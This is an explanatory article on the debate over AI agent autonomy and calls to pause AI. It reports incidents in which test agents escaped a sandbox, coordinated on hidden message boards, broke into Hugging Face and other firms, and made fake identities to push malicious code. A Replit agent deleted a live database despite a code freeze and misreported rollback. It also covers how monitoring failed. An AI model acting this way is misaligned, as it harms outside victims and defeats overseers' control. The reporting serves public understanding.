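# Public reactions to agentic AI and the debate over rapid autonomy or a pause

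## What AI agents are and how the argument about them began

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. A chatbot, by contrast, answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers. Companies began to market agents heavily at the end of 2024, and over the next two years firms started using them for software development and office work and gave them access to internal records. As the use of agents spread, people argued about how fast developers should build more capable systems and how much an agent should be allowed to do before a person has to approve.

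Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found the word "agent" used for everything from a single prompt and its reply to multi-step customer-support systems. They proposed defining agents as software that can make plans to fit its context, in environments that do not always respond the same way. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly, as any software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment.

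### One trip at three levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve, and how hard its actions are to undo. At the lowest level, the system only makes suggestions. For example, a chatbot can list flights and hotels and draft an itinerary, but the traveller makes every booking.

At the middle level, the system acts after approval. New Atlas reported that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could check the user's calendar, research flights and hotels, book restaurants and draft emails, with some approvals along the way. According to Tech Wire Asia's *ChatGPT agent can now do the work for you* (2025), the agent needed permission before it sent an email or booked travel, steps that are hard to undo.

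At the highest level, the system acts alone. The traveller provides dates, a budget and a payment card, and learns where they are staying when the confirmation arrives. If the system confuses June with July, a traveller who reads its suggestion will probably notice, and one who clicks "approve" may notice. A traveller whose agent acts alone has no chance to catch the mistake before the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

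Feng and colleagues divide the scale more finely, into five levels named after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback as the agent plans and carries out the job. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the fourth level as one where the user is an "approver" who has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past. At the fifth level, the user only observes. The label "approver" is slightly misleading, because human approval usually means that a person must confirm an agent's action before it takes effect, whereas an approver on this scale might hear nothing about the flight unless the card failed.

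Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. A very capable model can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. If they are right, capability and autonomy can change independently. A company could keep training stronger models but make every agent ask before spending money, or it could stop training altogether and let its existing agents run unattended. Much of the confusion about pausing AI comes from treating capability and autonomy as one thing.

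Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which branch the program takes, which tool it calls and whether it continues. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They call only this level "fully autonomous", and it is the only one they oppose building, because in their analysis the risks to people increase as users give up control.

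It is unclear where the top level begins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a terminal in which the agent runs code, with limited network access, so a consumer product had reached the top level by mid-2025 if the scale is read literally. But Mitchell and colleagues specify code "beyond predefined constraints", and *Defining AI Agents* still treats fully autonomous agents as something nobody operates yet. Whether an agent belongs at the top level depends almost entirely on those constraints.

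A few more terms come up often in this debate. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a trip under 1,000 dollars might book only the outbound flight. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* describes a larger case from summer 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked another company to get the answer sheets for a test. Testers try to contain such behaviour with a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, have been released, and its developer cannot recall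 the copies.

### Four things a "pause" might stop

Someone who says "pause AI" may want to stop the training of stronger models, their release, agents acting without approval, or the building of data centres. Each of these would affect different people.

Most of the famous appeals to halt AI concern training. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. PauseAI, an advocacy group founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, also wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition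 would have no set end date and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and strong public support for going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Stopping releases is a narrower demand than stopping training. In the week of the 2023 letter, a separate group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. Under such a halt, a lab could keep training models and could also use unreleased ones for its own projects, unless the rule covered internal use.

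The demand that agents should not act without approval concerns how a product behaves, however powerful its model is. Of the authors named so far, Mitchell and colleagues come closest to this demand, since they accept semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. But their title uses the word "developed", and they would stop developers from building fully autonomous agents at all.

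The pauses people have actually won are on data centre construction. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, covering projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In December, Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, reported that state legislators were pressing the governor to sign a stricter law. Not all of this is support for pausing AI. New York's order halts projects while officials study the electric grid, water, air quality and climate goals, and a county that objects to a substation may have no view on agents.

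One federal bill mixes several of these meanings. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presented it in March as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require the federal government to approve AI products before their release.

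Of these proposals, only a rule about approval would immediately change what the travel agent may do. Under a training pause, it would go on booking flights. The Future of Life Institute stated in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its proposal did not cover the use of systems already on the market. A stop on new releases would also leave the current version running. Under the Sanders bill, existing data centres would keep operating, although a shortage of new ones might in time make agents slower or more expensive to run. The most prominent calls therefore deal with systems that do not exist yet, while many complaints about agents come from people using current ones.

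### From Auto-GPT to the agents of 2026

Auto-GPT was the first agent to become famous. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released it on March 30, 2023, eight days after the pause letter. The user typed in a name, a role and an objective, with up to five sub-goals. The program had GPT-4 break the objective into smaller tasks, carried them out with a web browser and file storage, and used the results to choose the next step without waiting for the user. It became the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Somebody gave a version named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about people.

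Auto-GPT performed tasks poorly. It repeated finished tasks, invented facts and built on its own errors, and every step required another paid call to GPT-4. Avram Piltch, who reviewed it that April for Tom's Hardware, thought it "might be too autonomous to be useful" because it didn't ask what the user meant or let the user correct it along the way. He was objecting that it had more autonomy than its competence justified, which had little to do with the fears behind the letter.

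The letter's signatories feared a race between labs to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They wanted the labs to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The body of the letter does not mention agents. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects misaligned AI to cause human extinction, thought six months was far too short and argued for an indefinite halt.

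The labs did not pause. Half a year later, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. After a year, Aguirre (2024), a co-founder of the institute that wrote the letter, reached the same conclusion about the developers in *The Pause Letter*. He could point to a burst of government activity in those twelve months: a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter. The letter probably did more to make a pause something politicians could discuss, and the Sanders bill quotes it at length.

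Commercial agents arrived while that discussion went on. Feng and colleagues credit three products with adding to the enthusiasm: OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites through a browser, Google's Deep Research, which gathers sources and writes reports, and Cognition's Devin, which writes software. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes Altman as saying that people had been "very excited" about OpenAI's early agents but wanted their abilities in one place. The result was ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, which combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's own research tool, a code terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. Auto-GPT had required a programmer's set-up and a paid developer account, while the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists ChatGPT agent as part of a 20-dollar subscription. Altman told users to be careful about giving it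 access to email or bank accounts.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) now carries a notice that the post is outdated. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it described as the first to be "instrumental in creating itself", and open-source agents such as OpenClaw became popular outside the big labs. In July Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that AI had gone in four years from understanding language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics.

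There are fewer measures of how much ordinary work agents do than of how good they are. One comes from the security firm Netskope, which found that use of the Model Context Protocol had grown fourfold in ten weeks, according to Information Age. The protocol is a standard way of connecting AI models to a company's data and software. Netskope also found that 924 of every 10,000 security alerts now concerned AI services drawing sensitive data out of company systems. Netskope sells protection against this, and the number of connections doesn't show how many tasks agents complete. Still, the growth suggests that by the second half of 2026 companies were giving agents access to their internal systems faster than they had learned to limit it.

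The argument returned to the front pages in summer 2026, after disclosures that agents under test had broken into outside organisations. More than 1,250 AI researchers and executives, many of them at the leading labs, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age quotes the signatories as writing that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. This wording is more careful than Information Age's own introduction, which described the letter as a plea to slow AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, echoed the letter's title when he called on the industry to "pace the frontier", as Down To Earth's *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026) reported.

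### Four positions

People who want agents to gain autonomy quickly argue that agents are most useful when they can act without constant permission, and that delay has downsides too. Supporters of a pause want to halt a specific activity, usually the training of stronger models, until stated conditions are met. Advocates of a coordinated slowdown, or "pacing", want developers and countries to be able to limit the speed of development together, because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. A fourth camp would keep deploying agents but under strict limits, such as human approval for risky actions, narrow access to accounts and a working off switch.

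People do not always stay in one camp. Someone can support a pause in training and still be happy to let an agent book their holiday, and some people who want faster development also argue for limits. In 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, endorsed it on the grounds that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" in the announcement from Representative Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*.

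## The failures that each side cites

People in all four camps cite the same few incidents. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. Senator Sanders responded by calling on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and Representatives Lieu and Moran responded with their shutdown bill, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, instead called for "broad access to AI for every defender" in a comment that OpenAI (2026) published with its first statement.

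These arguments often mix product failures with test failures. When agents sold to customers have failed, they have mostly lost their own users' data or money, or embarrassed them. Almost all the known break-ins by agents at outside organisations happened while somebody was training or testing a model, usually with reduced safeguards.

### Failures in customers' hands

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building a web app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. After he had worked with the agent for nine days, it deleted the app's live database of executive contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the program should change. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. But this approval rule was only a text instruction, and the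 agent could still alter the live database.

Afterwards the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Those statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will readily write a confession for a user who accuses it. The agent's advice about repairs could have done more damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin the platform's rollback function would not restore the data. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

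The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the case as a "loss of production data", although the loss was temporary. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. A Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit, not Lemkin.

Lemkin blamed Replit. He wrote that he would never trust it again, and he accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV (2025). Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, accepted the blame, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Fast Company put some of the responsibility on users, who may overestimate what coding agents can do. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The separation matters most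 because it prevents the agent from reaching the live database, however it interprets its instructions.

Users of the open-source agent OpenClaw have no comparable vendor to refund them or impose a fix. In summer 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that one user had asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a gym class, and the agent broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. The stakes were tiny, but of the customers' agents in these accounts, this one came closest to the break-ins at the AI companies because it attacked a third party that had never agreed to deal with it.

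Another OpenClaw case involved a 19-year-old student in Manchester, whose agent, Gaskell, emailed reporters to pitch a story. The details are second-hand, from a Claw Times retelling of a Semafor report. Gaskell refused to tell one reporter whom else it had contacted, but when the reporter asked for its raw action logs, it handed them over, and they included the names and extracts from the emails. The logs also showed that another agent on the student's team had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without human approval. The student told Semafor that the technology was great but very new.

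An agent can also cause harm without acting on its own. At Meta, an engineer trusted an AI agent's advice and accidentally exposed user data, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Requiring human approval would probably have changed little, because the engineer had already accepted the bad advice.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the agent had affected its data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, staff found evidence on July 20 that OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the intrusion, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

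OpenAI had missed several warnings by then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet. By May 26 one of them had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool flagged behaviour that staff traced to the agents' improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents generated so much activity that the package service went down. Engineers closed off the access they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents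 had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public products from carrying out risky cyber work, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. A day later agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and on July 12 they collected more credentials from machines in four regions.

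Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which the agents used to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had given the impression of one or two agents. An "agent" here is one run of a model on one task, so the 700 were copies of a few models. They were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the experiment, but over 90% of the agents that were on the message board during the attack joined in.

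Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In July OpenAI also reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read. Its August report describes a break-in to an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, though the company found no effect on its customers' data.

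Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff took more than a week to learn about the attack, by which time nearly eight weeks had passed since an agent first got onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running such monitors on these tests. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

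OpenAI deactivated the research model, held back part of its training and tightened its test environments. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had rated the June 27 alert as that severe, the people on call might have had to stop the test under this rule.

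The outside investigation was narrow. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13. They took no payment. Their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. It also let the company redact non-public information. The figure of 1,200 agents therefore covers about a week, and nobody has published a comparable count for May and June. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported an objection from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that such groups depend on the lab's goodwill for access.

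### One contractor and three AI companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic staff started the review on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and identified all three cases the next day.

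Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI companies, had supplied the test environment. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network, and the prompt told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products, although they had received their usual safety training.

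In the most serious breach, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched the company's web domain. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a separate test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security firm, and the model used that firm's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

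The earliest of these attacks took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. IST pointed out that Hugging Face may have been an unusually alert target, since it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence. There could easily be other break-ins that neither the lab nor the victim has detected.

Two more disclosures followed within a week, and Irregular was involved in both. On August 4 OpenAI reported that one of its models had used credentials it found to operate a real website. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explains that Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake. On August 5 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an unnamed organisation. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar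 with the matter who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson replied that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sandbox escape (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as the first publicly confirmed autonomous attacks by frontier models on real people and companies.

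Some coverage blurred the differences between the incidents. The Washington Examiner, for instance, counted Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models had "escaped containment". As Transformer observed, only the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of anything. The Anthropic and Meta cases, and OpenAI's second one, all involved an internet connection that a single contractor, Irregular, should have closed, so they don't count as three independent failures of containment. The models' conduct is a separate issue, because all three companies' models broke into real systems once they were online.

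### Fake identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from August 4, covers one cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most were part of one long line of activity by one agent, so they represent far fewer than 19 separate incidents.

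That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. As in OpenAI's case, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

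The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had used its permission as a trusted tester to switch off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, about three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found the traffic through general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

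AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside a secure environment. Transformer and IST still considered this the most worrying of the incidents then known, because the agent had deceived people without being instructed to. It did the least damage of the test incidents, though AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse. AISI is now adding live monitoring and will require testers to justify internet access each time.

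### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

In late August, outsiders uncovered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reported on September 4 that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. Researchers from the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and their colleagues had found more than 15,000 edits by agents, starting in May. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents chose themselves. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and some discussed tampering with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called the tampering a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed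 that description.

The harm fell mainly on the site's moderator, who first noticed odd posts on June 2 and took them for spam. By mid-June there were thousands of edits a week. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks, tens of hours of work in total (Business Today, 2026). On June 19 an agent detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and directed the other agents to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

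OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the article appeared, according to two people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter, but the company confirmed the incident only afterwards. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's explanation that it had considered the case an instance of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. In an example that OpenAI had published in July, as IST summarises it, an agent got around its sandbox to propose a code change publicly, despite an instruction to post its results only on Slack. That behaviour is related, but the public could not have learned from the example that thousands of messages had swamped a stranger's website.

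OpenAI's duty to disclose depends on the country. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when, Nolan reported. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. No US law required disclosure. Representative Pat Ryan said he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had refused to answer.

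Other researchers then searched for more traces and by September 9 had found at least 12 more sites that the agents had reached, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They had also used access keys that people had left exposed online to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data were public, so the agents had bypassed a restriction on automated use without reaching anything secret, but one user's key ended up in a log that anyone could read.

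The researchers believe these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had permission to use the web. Ars Technica thought the wiki activity came from a test of hacking ability, but some of the tasks that surfaced later, such as finding cancer statistics for Iowa, look more like ordinary research. If they were ordinary research, agents also overstepped their limits when nobody had asked them to attack anything, which makes it harder to dismiss the summer's events as a side effect of hacking exercises.

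### Where the incidents happened

The test incidents are the best known, partly because they were the most dramatic and partly because AI companies keep detailed records of their tests. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs within days. A business whose staff use agents from several vendors seldom has such records, so small failures in ordinary use probably go unreported. In a SailPoint survey cited by ITPro, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorisation, and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. SailPoint sells software to control such access, and the percentages don't show how serious the cases were. In early August, AISI saw no clear sign that agents outside testing were behaving as its own had.

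In the table, "reduced" safeguards means that testers had switched off filters or monitoring that the public products have.

| Incident | In use or under test | Internet access | Safeguards | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | In use | Not a factor | Normal product settings | None known; the customer's database was gone until its recovery |
| OpenClaw and the gym, 2026 | In use | Intended | Unclear | Break-in at a gym, interference with a waiting list |
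| OpenClaw agent Gaskell, 2026 | In use | Intended | Unclear | Leak of reporters' names and emails |
| Meta engineer | In use inside the company | Not a factor | Unclear | Exposure of user data |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April 2026 | Under test | Open by mistake | Reduced | Break-ins at three organisations, theft of credentials, access to live data |
| DseWiki and other sites, from May 2026 | Training or testing | Apparently intended, but probably not for posting | Unclear | Tens of hours of a moderator's work, misuse of other people's access keys |
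| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Under test, after warning signs in training | Not intended; agents broke out | Reduced | Major breach of Hugging Face, some private data taken, outside accounts used |
| AISI, July 2026 | Under test | Intended | Reduced | Attempts to deceive real people; no resulting harm found |
| OpenAI's case at Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Under test | Open by mistake | Reduced | Unauthorised use of a real website |
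| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed August 2026 | Under test | Open by mistake | Unclear | Break-in at one organisation, reported changes to its systems |

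## The case for giving agents more autonomy quickly

People who want to move fast have different goals. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, mainly wants fewer rules. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly wants faster development. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, argue most directly for autonomy itself, because they want agents to take over entire jobs. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, said in 2025 that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

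### Fewer rules or faster products

Sacks has been fairly consistent. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape the industry's rules to suit itself (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). At Davos in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In an interview around June he described the alarm about AI as "almost like a moral panic", but he also said he was open to evidence and put Anthropic's Mythos model "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

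Sacks does not object to a slower pace itself. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing in September 2026, he told them to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected the antitrust exemption and government approval process they also wanted. He thinks companies should decide how fast to go and pay for the harm they cause.

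Huang's statements are harder to reconcile. In January 2026 he said that putting more money into AI makes society safer, according to VCPost's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Urges People to Stop Talking About AI's Potential* (2026). In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a change noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the August advice was conditional, but his tone had hardened. He also called in September for AI development to go "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Nvidia has a commercial interest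 in faster development because it would sell many of the chips needed.

Sam Altman has moved further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls him a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the Hugging Face break-in he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some executives changed their minds about rules without wanting to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that in June 2026 several who had backed President Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his improvised controls on AI worse than anything Biden had proposed. They seem to have found that a government without settled rules can still intervene, and that it does so less predictably.

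### What delay would cost

One argument for speed is that slowing down AI would cause more deaths than it prevents. The argument assumes that AI able to do most human work would greatly accelerate medicine and raise incomes, so with each year of delay, some people die or stay poor who otherwise would not. It also assumes that delay would do little to make AI safer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a blunt version in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

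Matthew Barnett, another founder of Mechanize, makes a more careful argument. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), he writes that he would accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because slower medical progress might mean nearly a billion more deaths in that time.

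About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade, so Barnett's figure of a billion looks high. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If advanced AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a delay would have to lower the risk by 0.75 points for each year it lasts to break even. Barnett's ten-year delay lowers it by only 0.1 points a year, so it would lead to far more deaths than it prevents. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.075 points a year, and the delay he rejects would save lives. This calculation leaves out future generations and how many years each person would gain.

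The argument about income is similar. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most later progress depended on it. According to the essay, simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. One reader replied that growth would exceed 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would still be fitting existing models into robots and other uses. A response to that comment said that most pause advocates want to limit the supply of chips, which would slow robotics too.

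Barnett also thinks these gains require agents. In the discussion under his essay, he doubts that specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will do much for human health by themselves. He points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on other industries, such as plants that liquefy helium. He expects more from general-purpose agents that can work across the whole economy, but concedes that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky".

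The argument depends most on the third premise. Barnett believes that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He notes that models have become better at following users' wishes and that they behave ethically in the vast majority of interactions. He wrote this in January 2026, six months before the break-ins. Those incidents show that good behaviour in most interactions is limited reassurance when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents, since a small share of them can get into another company's servers. The incidents do not show that AI threatens human survival.

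The harm from delay also depends on what is delayed. A long halt to training might postpone medical discoveries, but a rule that an agent must ask before it spends money or deletes a database would postpone very few.

### People as the bottleneck

An agent that needs permission for every step can only work as fast as someone can approve each one. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, illustrate this with the job of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand fully autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without people. The three argue that the same logic applies to virtually every job, and expect machines to eventually take over almost all of them.

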